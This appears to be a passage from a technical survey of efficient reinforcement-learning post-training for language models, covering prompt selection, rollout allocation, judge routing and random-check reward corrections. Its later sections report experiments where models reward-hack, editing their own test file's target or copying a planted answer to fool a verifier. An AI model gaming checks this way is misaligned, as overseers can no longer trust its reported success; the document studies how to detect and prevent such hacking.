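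A good predictor should stay near 50 per cent on such rollouts and let them continue. Precog-RM did so only in part. On AgentClinic, where its predictions from prefixes were close to chance, it still stopped a quarter of the rollouts at θ = 0.8, compared with 69 per cent on τ²-Bench. Gill and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that it abstains correctly, but in training that quarter would have received rewards little better than random.

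Even accurate probabilities can harm training when the last action matters most. Suppose a shop assistant agent handles every step of a return correctly but sends the refund to the wrong card a quarter of the time. Just before the refund, its chance of success is 0.75. With θ = 0.7, all 16 rollouts stop there with a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy is not trained on the refund, the one step it still gets wrong. If four of the 16 must run to the end, about one of them will send the refund to the wrong card. That rollout gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −3.87, which pushes the policy away from the mistake.

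## Predicting how often a prompt will be solved

Zhai and Wang's rule stops a group of similar attempts after ten actions, but the developer still spends compute on those ten actions. Predicting how often the current policy solves a prompt lets the developer skip unhelpful prompts before generating or scoring anything.

### When a whole group succeeds or fails

If the eight answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, even though all its answers had to be generated and scored. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) calls such groups silent, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* calls them degenerate.

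Let p be the prompt's success rate, the probability that one response from the current policy is correct. With k independent responses, the chance that all are correct is p^k and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so

P(mixed group) = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate p | Mixed group, k = 8 | Mixed group, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
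| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | nearly 1 |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 95 per cent of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 5 per cent of the time.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages add up to 8 in any group of eight responses that includes both correct and incorrect ones. If one response is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If four are correct, they get +1 and the others get −1. Sha and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that difficulty determines how often a prompt provides a signal.

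Dynamic sampling, part of a training recipe called DAPO, replaces silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward. The policy answers extra prompts, the verifier scores every response, and the trainer discards silent groups until it has a full batch of mixed ones. If a third of groups are mixed, this takes three times as many responses as the update uses. The verifier must score the discarded responses too, because the trainer needs their rewards to identify silent groups.

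### A success record for each prompt

*Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) proposed a method that uses less compute, Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS). The paper uses the term "amortized prompt evaluation" for replacing trial runs of the language model with a small statistical model that predicts their outcome. The small model learns from rewards the training run already produces, so it needs no extra labels. MoPPS fits Amos's definition of amortisation only loosely, because it keeps a separate record for each prompt and learns nothing from what prompts have in common.

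The record is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters, α and β, act as counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α/(α + β). Every prompt starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. MoPPS picks a random set of candidate prompts, larger than the batch.
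2. It draws a random success rate from each candidate's Beta distribution.
3. It keeps the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5.
4. The policy writes k responses to each selected prompt, the verifier scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. For each selected prompt with s correct responses, MoPPS updates the record:

α ← λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + s

β ← λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + (k − s)

α₀ and β₀ are the starting values. Drawing at random in step 2, instead of using the mean, is called Thompson sampling. A prompt with a long record near 0.5 usually gives a draw near 0.5, and an untried prompt occasionally does too, so MoPPS favours prompts with such a record but still tries new ones.

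The constant λ controls how quickly old results lose weight. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in eight attempts and, many steps later, seven times in eight. With λ = 1, old results keep their full weight, and the record becomes Beta(9, 9) with a mean of 0.50. With λ = 0.5, it becomes Beta(8.5, 5.5) with a mean of 0.61, which is closer to the policy's present ability. Qu and colleagues used 0.5 for two of their tasks and 1 for the third, where they considered the policy's behaviour more stable. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, 0.5 worked better than either extreme, because λ = 1 gave outdated results full weight and λ = 0 left too little evidence.

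They also prove a bound on the error of the estimated rate. If the true rate moves by at most δ per step, then with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2kη²),

error now < λ(previous error + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

This bound guarantees very little. For any λ below 1, applying it repeatedly brings it to at least 0.5, even if the policy stops changing and η is zero. Always guessing 0.5 does as well, since that guess can't be wrong by more than 0.5. The measurements are better evidence, since the rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for an unrelated one) rose above 0.5 across tasks and models.

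The table gives final accuracy in per cent. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks, for models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The other figures come from held-out problems of the same type as the training problems, and those in Geometry3k include diagrams. MoPPS generated the same number of rollouts as random selection.

| Training task and model | Random prompts | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS | MoPPS rollouts as a share of dynamic sampling's |
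|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 48.6 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 25% |
| MATH, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 25% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 3B | 69.9 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 22% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 24% |
| Geometry3k, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 40.7 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 39% |
| Geometry3k, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.2 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 42% |

MoPPS performs nearly as well as dynamic sampling in every comparison, with a fraction of the rollouts. In the first row, it generated 737,000 responses against 2.9 million. Scoring these answers with a program costs almost nothing, but at the half a cent per response that Xie and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, the difference would be about $11,000. MoPPS uses as many rollouts per step as random selection but produces a better policy. The gain on MATH may somewhat overstate this benefit, because training on random prompts collapsed there, which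 Qu and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in the policy's responses.

### Sharing evidence between prompts

Keeping a separate record for each prompt works only if the policy returns to the same prompts. In the MATH runs, the smaller model saw each of the 7,500 problems about 12 times on average, and the larger model saw each five times. DeepScaler, another mathematics collection, has 40,315 problems. A run that makes one pass through them at 256 prompts per step is nearly over by the time MoPPS has a record for a problem.

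Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, address this with Generalizable Predictive Prompt Selection (GPS), published in February 2026. One network with 20 million parameters predicts the success rate of every prompt. It has two inputs:

- An embedding of the prompt's text, which stays the same throughout training.
- A context vector z, which summarises the policy's current ability. A small transformer reads the previous batch's prompts and success rates and outputs a probability distribution over z.

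The predicted rate is the average over several draws of z. During training, a second transformer takes the current batch's results as input and outputs its own distribution over z. The loss is lower when predictions from that z are accurate and when the two distributions are close, so the first transformer learns to anticipate the next batch's results from the previous batch's. If the policy suddenly improves at geometry, the predicted rates for geometry problems it has never attempted can rise too.

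A prompt's difficulty is hard to predict from its text alone. When Qu and colleagues held the policy fixed and estimated each problem's success rate from the rates of similar problems, the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true rates. They also prove that the best predictor based on all past results can't have a larger average squared error than the best one based on a single prompt's results. This would be true of any additional information, and it doesn't show that their network comes close to the best predictor. In a comparison under random prompt selection, however, GPS ranked prompts more accurately than MoPPS.

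GPS favours prompts whose predicted solve rate is close to 0.5, and it also tries to keep each batch varied. It adds prompts one at a time, favouring those whose embeddings are far from those of prompts already in the batch and in the previous batch. Removing the variety term clearly lowered performance.

The next table gives average accuracy, with training time in brackets. The mathematics averages cover five benchmarks.

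| Training task and model | Random prompts | MoPPS | Dynamic sampling | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaler, R1-Distill 1.5B | 54.9 (16 h) | 55.4 (17 h) | 56.5 (30 h) | 56.5 (16 h) |
| DeepScaler, R1-Distill 7B | 65.5 (40 h) | 65.9 (42 h) | 67.0 (77 h) | 67.4 (49 h) |
| Countdown, Qwen3 4B | 62.5 (2.9 h) | 63.4 (2.8 h) | 66.2 (4.9 h) | 66.6 (3.4 h) |
| Countdown, Qwen3 8B | 62.9 (4.3 h) | 65.7 (4.3 h) | 68.5 (6.9 h) | 68.6 (5.0 h) |

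MoPPS beat random selection by about three points on MATH but only about half a point on DeepScaler, which fits the difference in visits per problem. GPS matched dynamic sampling with 31 to 34 per cent as many rollouts. Training time fell less, by 28 to 47 per cent, because policy updates take the same time under both methods. GPS took nine hours longer than random selection to train the 7B model because its prompts drew longer responses. Part of its 1.9-point lead over random selection might disappear if random selection also had those nine hours.

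In this literature, savings in rollouts often differ from savings in time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* compares 80 methods, of which only 12 were reported both to run a given set of rollouts more efficiently and to need fewer rollouts for learning.

Rubrics and other graded rewards have no success rate to predict, and responses seldom tie exactly. In a preliminary test on Countdown with continuous rewards, Qu and colleagues instead trained GPS to predict the variance of a group's rewards, and it still did better than random selection. Variance is therefore a more natural target than success rate when an evaluator returns graded scores.

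### Why a mean of one half can mislead

A mean of 0.5 may describe a prompt that the policy solves half the time, or one about which the predictor knows nothing. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. If p is uncertain and has mean μ, then

E[p(1 − p)] = μ(1 − μ) − Var(p)

Uncertainty about p therefore always lowers the expected variance. For a Beta distribution, the expected variance is αβ / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)], which gives 0.167 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.238 for Beta(10, 10), although both have a mean of 0.5. The first value is lower because an untried prompt may turn out to be trivial or impossible, while a prompt with nine successes and nine failures is almost certainly neither.

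The chance of a mixed group behaves the same way. Sha and colleagues average it over the whole Beta distribution, which gives

U = 1 − [(α)_k + (β)_k] / (α + β)_k, where (a)_k = a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)

With k = 8, U is 0.78 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.98 for Beta(10, 10). Putting the mean straight into the earlier formula would give 0.99 for both.

Always choosing the prompt with the highest U means returning to the first useful prompts found until the policy has nearly mastered them. If an untried prompt gets two correct responses out of eight, its record becomes Beta(3, 7) and its U rises to 0.87, which is higher than the U of any prompt the policy has yet to attempt. A prompt with anywhere from two to six correct responses would also rank above the untried ones. Thompson sampling avoids this because the rate it draws for an untried prompt is sometimes near 0.5.

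### Starting from another model's success rates

Early in training, MoPPS has no records, and U is the same for every prompt. ThinkPrior, which Sha and colleagues published in September 2026, fills the gap with a smaller model's results. Before training begins, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers every prompt 16 times, and the verifier marks the answers. If the share correct is φ, the prompt starts at

α = 4φ + 0.001 and β = 4(1 − φ) + 0.001

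A problem that the smaller model solved in 12 of 16 attempts starts at about Beta(3, 1). The 16 answers count as only about four observations because they come from a different model. Training then selects the prompts with the highest U and adds the policy's own successes and failures to their records without discounting.

Sha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 MATH problems for 60 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight responses to each. The table gives means over three runs. MATH500 is a separate set of test problems.

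| Selection method | Silent groups, first ten steps | Rollouts per step | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.9% | 64 | 54.5% |
| MoPPS | 42.5% | 64 | 56.1% |
| Highest U, every prompt starting at Beta(1, 1) | 20.4% | 64 | 52.8% |
| ThinkPrior | 13.8% | 64 | 56.1% |
| Dynamic sampling | 36.2% | about 138 | 60.5% |
| ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling | 15.8% | about 123 | 60.5% |

MoPPS produced no fewer silent groups than random selection in the first ten steps, which is expected with so few records. The rule that picks the highest U halved the number of silent groups without outside information, probably by repeating prompts that had already worked.

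In a larger comparison, with 16 runs each, ThinkPrior had 55 per cent fewer early silent groups than the same rule without the smaller model's results. Its final accuracy was 0.7 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5, so reducing early silent groups did not measurably improve the policy. A version that estimated difficulty from the length of another model's reasoning had more silent groups than ThinkPrior but scored 58.2 per cent on MATH500. With three runs, that result could be due to chance, but the share of silent groups evidently predicts only loosely how well a policy learns.

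ThinkPrior saved rollouts most clearly when combined with dynamic sampling, reducing the number in a run from 8,256 to 7,381 (10.6 per cent) at the same accuracy. However, the smaller model first had to write 4,000 responses. If each response took as much compute as one of the policy's own, the developer would recover that compute in the fifth run. If compute is proportional to model size, recovering it would take about two runs, so a developer who trains only once would use more compute overall in either case.

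### Giving prompts different numbers of rollouts

A developer can change how many responses the policy generates for a prompt instead of skipping it. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, February 2026) describes such a method, called VIP. It predicts success rates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which prompts with similar embeddings tend to have similar rates. Each new result therefore also changes the estimates for similar prompts.

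VIP uses the predictions to reduce the noise in the policy update. For RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, Nguyen and colleagues derive the variance that a prompt with n rollouts contributes:

Var = 4σ²p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

where σ² measures how much the size of the gradient differs between responses. The derivation assumes that a response's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient, and they support this with a statistical test. VIP then finds the numbers of rollouts that minimise the total variance for a fixed budget. If σ² is the same for every prompt, n − 1 should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)). With 16 rollouts for two prompts, one at p = 0.5 and one at p = 0.05, the first gets 11 and the second gets 5. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than with equal allocation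 on mathematical reasoning and information retrieval.

Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) give hard prompts more rollouts in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*. Llama 3.2 3B needed at least eight attempts to get a first correct answer on more than 28 per cent of the MATH training problems. In one of their examples, an easy question gets four rollouts and a hard one gets 12.

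AdaRoll-GRPO, a method from Moradi Kalarde and colleagues, allocates rollouts one at a time. After each reward, it updates its estimate of that question's success rate and uses a table computed before training to find the best question to try next. One goal they consider is to maximise the smallest reward variance among the questions, which moves rollouts away from questions that already have both right and wrong answers. They report consistent gains over ordinary GRPO with the same total budget. Since each choice depends on earlier rewards, a slow evaluator would delay generation.

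At p = 0.05, five rollouts give a 23 per cent chance of a mixed group, and 12 give 46 per cent. VIP allocates the smaller number because a prompt that nearly always fails adds little noise, but such a prompt also adds little signal. VIP suits a developer who wants steady updates from problems the policy can sometimes solve. AdaRoll's allocation makes more sense if the goal is to solve problems on which the policy still nearly always fails.

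### Steering the sampling without setting the reward

None of these predictions enters the reward. If MoPPS predicts 0.5 for a problem that the policy always solves, the group is silent and eight rollouts are wasted. But if Precog-RM wrongly stops a rollout as a success, the policy is rewarded for a failure and learns to repeat it. The policy can also exploit a predictor that supplies rewards, whereas changing its response can't earn it a higher score from one that only selects prompts.

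Selection can still distort what the policy learns by changing the mix of prompts. On MATH, both MoPPS and dynamic sampling chose longer problems than random selection did. That may help, since long problems can demand more reasoning, but it also gives the policy less practice on short ones.

The most serious form of this error is wrongly predicting that a prompt will never be solved. A prompt with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a 43 per cent chance of failing every attempt in a group of eight. In MoPPS, the distribution over its success rate then becomes Beta(1, 9). If a prompt can enter the batch only when a draw from its distribution falls between 0.3 and 0.7, this one has about a one in 25 chance of such a draw each time it is a candidate. After three failed groups with λ = 1, the setting used for MATH, the distribution is Beta(1, 25) and the chance falls to about one in 7,500.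 With λ = 0.5, the chance never falls below about one in 430.

A prompt's record also stays the same until the prompt is selected again, because MoPPS discounts past results only for the prompts it selects. If the policy learns the missing skill from other problems in the meantime, the old failures still count as much as before. Discounting every prompt's record at every step would gradually reduce their weight.

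ThinkPrior is more prone to this error. If the smaller model fails a problem 16 times, U starts at 0.001. If it solves a problem once in 16 attempts, U is still 0.04 after the policy has failed that problem 40 times, so ThinkPrior would return to it before trying the problem that the smaller model never solved. Yet 16 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17 per cent, at which more than three quarters of groups would be mixed. The larger policy may well do better than the smaller model, but ThinkPrior makes no random draws that would reveal this.

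GPS can raise its estimate for a neglected problem when the policy improves on similar ones, but it has a different weakness, which Qu and colleagues describe as a feedback loop. The predictor is trained on the results of the prompts it chooses, so if it concentrates on a few kinds of prompt, its estimates for the others get worse and it becomes even less likely to choose them. This is one reason GPS includes the variety term.

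Wrongly abandoned prompts leave a gap in the policy's training, but a developer can easily find and repair it. Running eight rollouts on each of 100 long-neglected prompts adds about 0.1 per cent to the 737,000 rollouts of the smaller MATH run. Any prompt that produces a mixed group can go back into training with correct rewards.

Keeping selection separate from reward offers less protection when the scores come from a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose the judge's verdicts on one prompt are no better than coin flips. Ninety-nine per cent of groups of eight responses will then contain both passes and failures, however good the responses are, and training can't move the apparent success rate away from one half. A selector that favours rates near 0.5 would keep choosing this prompt, so the policy would train most often on prompts where the judge is least reliable.

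## Sending only some responses to the expensive evaluator

Choosing prompts well reduces the number of wasted rollouts, but every remaining rollout needs a score. The predictor can score most of them, and the expensive evaluator can score the rest. One way to divide them is to send the evaluator the cases in which the predictor is uncertain. Another is to send it a random share and use the predictor's errors on that share to correct for its errors on the rest.

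### Measuring how unfamiliar a pair is

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests the first rule. Its predictor, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 6,766 human comparisons, reads a prompt with two responses and outputs the difference between their rewards. The expensive evaluator is DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it picks a winner or declares a tie.

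The last layer of the predictor is an approximate Gaussian process. It turns the model's internal state into a vector of features φ and multiplies it by learned weights β to get a raw difference, g = φ·β. After training, one more pass through the data records which features the training pairs covered:

C⁻¹ = τI + Σ_i s_i(1 − s_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

Here s_i is the predicted probability for training pair i, I is the identity matrix and τ is a constant. For a new pair, the uncertainty and the final prediction are

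u = √(1 + λ φᵀCφ)

reward difference = g / u

with λ as a scaling constant. Suppose τ and λ are both 1, and a pair has a single feature that also appeared in 100 training pairs, each with a predicted probability of one half. Then C is 1/26 and u is 1.02. If the feature never appeared in training, C is 1 and u is 1.41. A raw difference of 2 becomes a preference probability of 88 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. When u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1.

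The method works on pairs of responses because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, which would distort a measure of uncertainty based on single responses. If one reward model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 8 and 6, the models differ by 5 on each response. Both responses would therefore be labelled highly uncertain, even though both models score the first response 2 points above the second.

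### Turning verdicts into advantages

Xu and colleagues train the policy with RLOO, which needs only the differences between responses to the same prompt. With K responses, the advantage of response i is

A_i = [Σ_{j≠i} (r_i − r_j)] / (K − 1)

A verdict from DeepSeek-R1 becomes a difference of log((1 − ε)/ε) for the winner, with ε a small number, and a tie becomes zero.

Suppose the predictor puts response A ahead of B by 0.5 and ahead of C by 0.2, but behind D by 0.4. A's advantage is the mean of these differences, 0.1. If the pair A and D is unfamiliar and DeepSeek-R1 ranks A higher, then with ε = 0.05 the −0.4 becomes +2.94 and A's advantage rises to 1.21. D's advantage falls by the same amount. One judgement from DeepSeek-R1 can therefore outweigh several predictions, which makes sense only if DeepSeek-R1 is nearly always right. Its accuracy on one of the benchmarks below was 88 per cent,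 which would justify a difference of about 2.0 rather than 2.94.

### Gains over random calls

Xu and colleagues tested the routing rule against sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two collections of labelled pairs. RM-Bench is harder because its responses vary in style in ways meant to mislead reward models.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
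|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, so routing took more time than the same number of random calls. With 24 per cent of RewardBench pairs sent, routing took 540 seconds and random calls took 361. Routing was still more efficient, reaching 89.2 per cent accuracy in 245 seconds, while random calls needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1 per cent.

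The evidence from training is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The table shows the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The model's win rate before this training was 24.5 per cent.

| Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| about 6.5% | 28.9 | 26.5 |
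| about 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| about 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 |

Routing beat random calls at every budget, but most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the predictor alone. Two of the three policies trained with random calls did worse than the one trained without any calls. Better labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so differences of a point or two may be chance. On MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, the policy trained with the fewest random calls tied for the best score. The experiment also lacks a policy trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts for every pair, which would show how much of the judge's benefit the 18 per cent captured.

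### Unfamiliar input and divided opinion

A predicted preference near 50 per cent can mean that people are divided about two responses, or that the predictor's training data contained nothing like them. A better evaluator can help in the second case, but not much in the first. Xu and colleagues therefore decide when to use the better evaluator based on u, which measures distance from the training data, and ignore how close g is to zero.

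Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use uncertainty without calling an evaluator at all. Their predictor, PURM, gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. They measure the overlap between two such distributions as

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

A response's uncertainty u is its average overlap with other recent responses. The policy trains on μ − λu, where λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty.

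This measure rises with both kinds of uncertainty. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, u rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as the predictor grew more confident in the opposite preference. u was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. Why a reward is unreliable may not matter for a penalty, but a router that used u would waste calls on pairs on which people disagree.

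Sun and colleagues report that a policy trained with an ordinary reward model peaked at around step 600 and then declined, whereas one trained with the penalty kept improving for longer and reached a higher win rate. But the penalty is smaller for extreme scores, including those that are extreme by mistake. Suppose recent responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1 and receives the full penalty. A response with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has an overlap of only 0.14, and raising its standard deviation to 4 increases the overlap only to 0.54.

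A penalty also lowers the reward for unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. An excellent answer in an unusual style loses as much reward as a poor one with the same u, and the only way to tell them apart is to call the evaluator.

### Checking at random and correcting

Under the second rule, which doesn't need a measure of uncertainty, the developer sends each response to the expensive evaluator with probability q. Let r̂ be the predictor's score for a response, let r be the score the expensive evaluator would give it, and let Z be 1 if the response is sent and 0 otherwise.

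The obvious approach is to use r for checked responses and r̂ for the rest. On average, this gives (1 − q)r̂ + qr, which removes only a share q of the error. To remove all of it, each error that a check finds has to count for the similar errors that went unchecked, so the correction divides by q:

estimate = r̂ + (Z/q)(r − r̂)

Z equals q on average, so the mean of the estimate is r̂ + (r − r̂) = r, however bad the predictor is. The variance is

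(r − r̂)² (1 − q)/q

For example, a worthless response might have r = 0 but a predicted score of r̂ = 1. With q = 0.1, the estimate is 1 if nobody checks the response and 1 + 10(0 − 1) = −9 if someone does.

| Rule | Unchecked (9 in 10) | Checked (1 in 10) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace checked scores | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Replace and reweight | 1 | −9 | 0 | 9 |

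The variance depends on the square of the predictor's error. If the predictor were wrong by 0.1 instead of 1, the variance would be 0.09, so the correction adds little noise when the predictor is good.

The formula has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator, which researchers use to evaluate one decision rule using data collected under a different one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are right. Here, the developer knows the sampling probability q because they set it.

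### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea in statistics, combining a few true labels with many predictions to estimate an average. Suppose a predictor's scores for 10,000 responses average 0.70. The evaluator scores a random 500 of them, and on those the predictor's scores average 0.08 higher than the evaluator's. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.62.

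Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, describe a refinement called PPI++, which scales the predictions by a weight w. For one response, this becomes

estimate = w·r̂ + (Z/q)(r − w·r̂)

The mean is still r for any fixed w. If the predictions are useless, w can shrink to zero, and the estimate then uses only the labels. Sargent and colleagues extend the method to platforms that collect more human comparisons for some pairs of models than for others. They divide each human correction by the probability of choosing that pair. In experiments with synthetic data, the extended method cut the cost of ranking models by up to 53 per cent.

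Averaging over many responses reduces the noise. If a predictor is wrong by 1 on each of 1,000 responses and q is 0.1, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.09. A policy update also averages over a batch, but each estimate first determines whether its own response is made more or less likely. One response gets the −9, while nine equally bad ones still get a reward of 1. The noise cancels only over many updates, during which the policy changes.

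### How GRPO biases the correction

In the group of four responses from the first section, the correct rewards were 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the predictor scored the last response, D, at 0.9. With q = 0.1, checking D gives an estimate of 0.9 + 10(0.3 − 0.9) = −5.1. The table compares the correct advantages with the average advantages after correction, first with only the mean subtracted and then also divided by the standard deviation, as in GRPO.

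| Response | Correct, mean subtracted | Corrected, on average | Correct, GRPO | Corrected, GRPO, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.30 | +1.41 | +0.97 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| D | −0.30 | −0.30 | −1.41 | +0.73 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the correction, which is otherwise exact, and the policy learns to favour D, its worst response. When D is checked, its estimate of −5.1 inflates the standard deviation, so its advantage is only −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four. That isn't enough to offset the +1 that D gets the nine times in ten it isn't checked. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) omits the division for a related reason, which is that dividing makes each advantage a nonlinear function of every reward in the group and biases the gradient.

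Clipping causes a similar problem. Suppose a token's correct advantage is 0, but the estimate is +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. If the new policy makes the token 1.5 times as likely as the old one did, and the ratio is clipped at 1.2, then a positive advantage has no effect and a negative one has its full effect. On average, the updates therefore make the token less likely, when they should leave its probability unchanged. This doesn't happen in the first update after sampling, when the two policies are still the same.

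### The correction in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested the correction in reinforcement learning. In their Countdown-Code environment, a model writes an arithmetic expression that should reach a target number, along with a file that tests it. A cheap check runs the test, so the model can pass by changing the target in its own file, which the researchers count as a hack. A stronger check compares the expression with the original numbers. The cheap check is a program, not a trained predictor, but the formula works with scores from either.

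They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 40 steps from a checkpoint where a quarter of its responses were hacks. A pass received a reward of 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2. They set the correct score for a hack at −0.8, as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. They checked 28 per cent of passing responses, so a caught hack received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or −5.94. They ran this version without dividing by the standard deviation.

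They also tried a correction that keeps the division. It checks all the passing responses in a randomly chosen group, computes the advantages with and without the check, and reweights the difference:

corrected advantage = A(r̂) + (Z/q)(A(r) − A(r̂))

This is unbiased at the moment of sampling because the division happens before the reweighting. But in the four-response example, D's advantage would be +1 most of the time and about −23 after a check. Many training programs limit the size of the gradient, which would remove part of that correction.

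The comparison method uses no reweighting. It sorts the groups by how many of their responses pass the initial check, then sends whole groups to the expensive evaluator, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. The last column gives accuracy on new problems minus this method's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Responses checked | Reweighted? | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems |
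|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with fewest passes | no | under 1% | baseline |
| Random single responses | yes, rewards | under 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 lower |
| Random groups | yes, advantages | 0.35 to 2.19% | 8.0 to 11.5 lower |
| Random groups (one run) | no | 50.12% | 5.3 lower |
| All passing responses | not needed | under 2% | 2.2 lower to 2.1 higher |

Both corrections nearly eliminated hacking but trained less accurate policies. Checking every response didn't reduce accuracy in this way, although the group correction gives the same update on average. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of the estimates and to which groups were checked. When they added the standard deviation back to the reward correction in a single run, 19.06 per cent of late responses were hacks, which fits the four-response calculation.

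The reward of −0.8 for a caught hack also matters. When a caught hack had the same target as an ordinary failure, 0.2, the hacking rate after the reward correction was still 14.73 per cent in one run. The formula gives this target when r is the strong check's own verdict. In these runs, the reward correction brought hacking below 1 per cent only when the penalty was harsher than that verdict.

Random checks without reweighting did little to reduce hacking in the second environment, which used LeetCode programming problems. A hack received a reward of 3.5 if unchecked and −2.5 if checked, while an ordinary failure received 0.5. With a third of passing responses checked at random, a hack still received about 1.5 on average, three times the reward for an ordinary failure. Late in training, the hacking rate was 46 to 56 per cent across three runs with random checks, compared with 53 per cent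 in a run with no checks.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses random checks to correct the gradient instead of the reward. The method steers the policy away from the hacks that the checks find, in a direction that shouldn't reduce the verifier's acceptance rate. In the experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier read only the last two digits. The prompt included a wrong answer with the right last two digits, so the model could hack the verifier by copying it. Under ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of test answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When a quarter of the accepted answers were checked during training, 95.2 per cent of test answers were correct. The task is tiny, but the result shows that partial checking can reverse an almost complete failure.

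Another approach estimates how often the verifier is wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that if a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate of ρ⁻, the gradient computed without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ but keeps its direction. With rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the gradient would be 70 per cent of its correct size. This holds for random errors, but a hack passes because of what the response contains, so the policy can learn to repeat it.

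### Errors made with confidence

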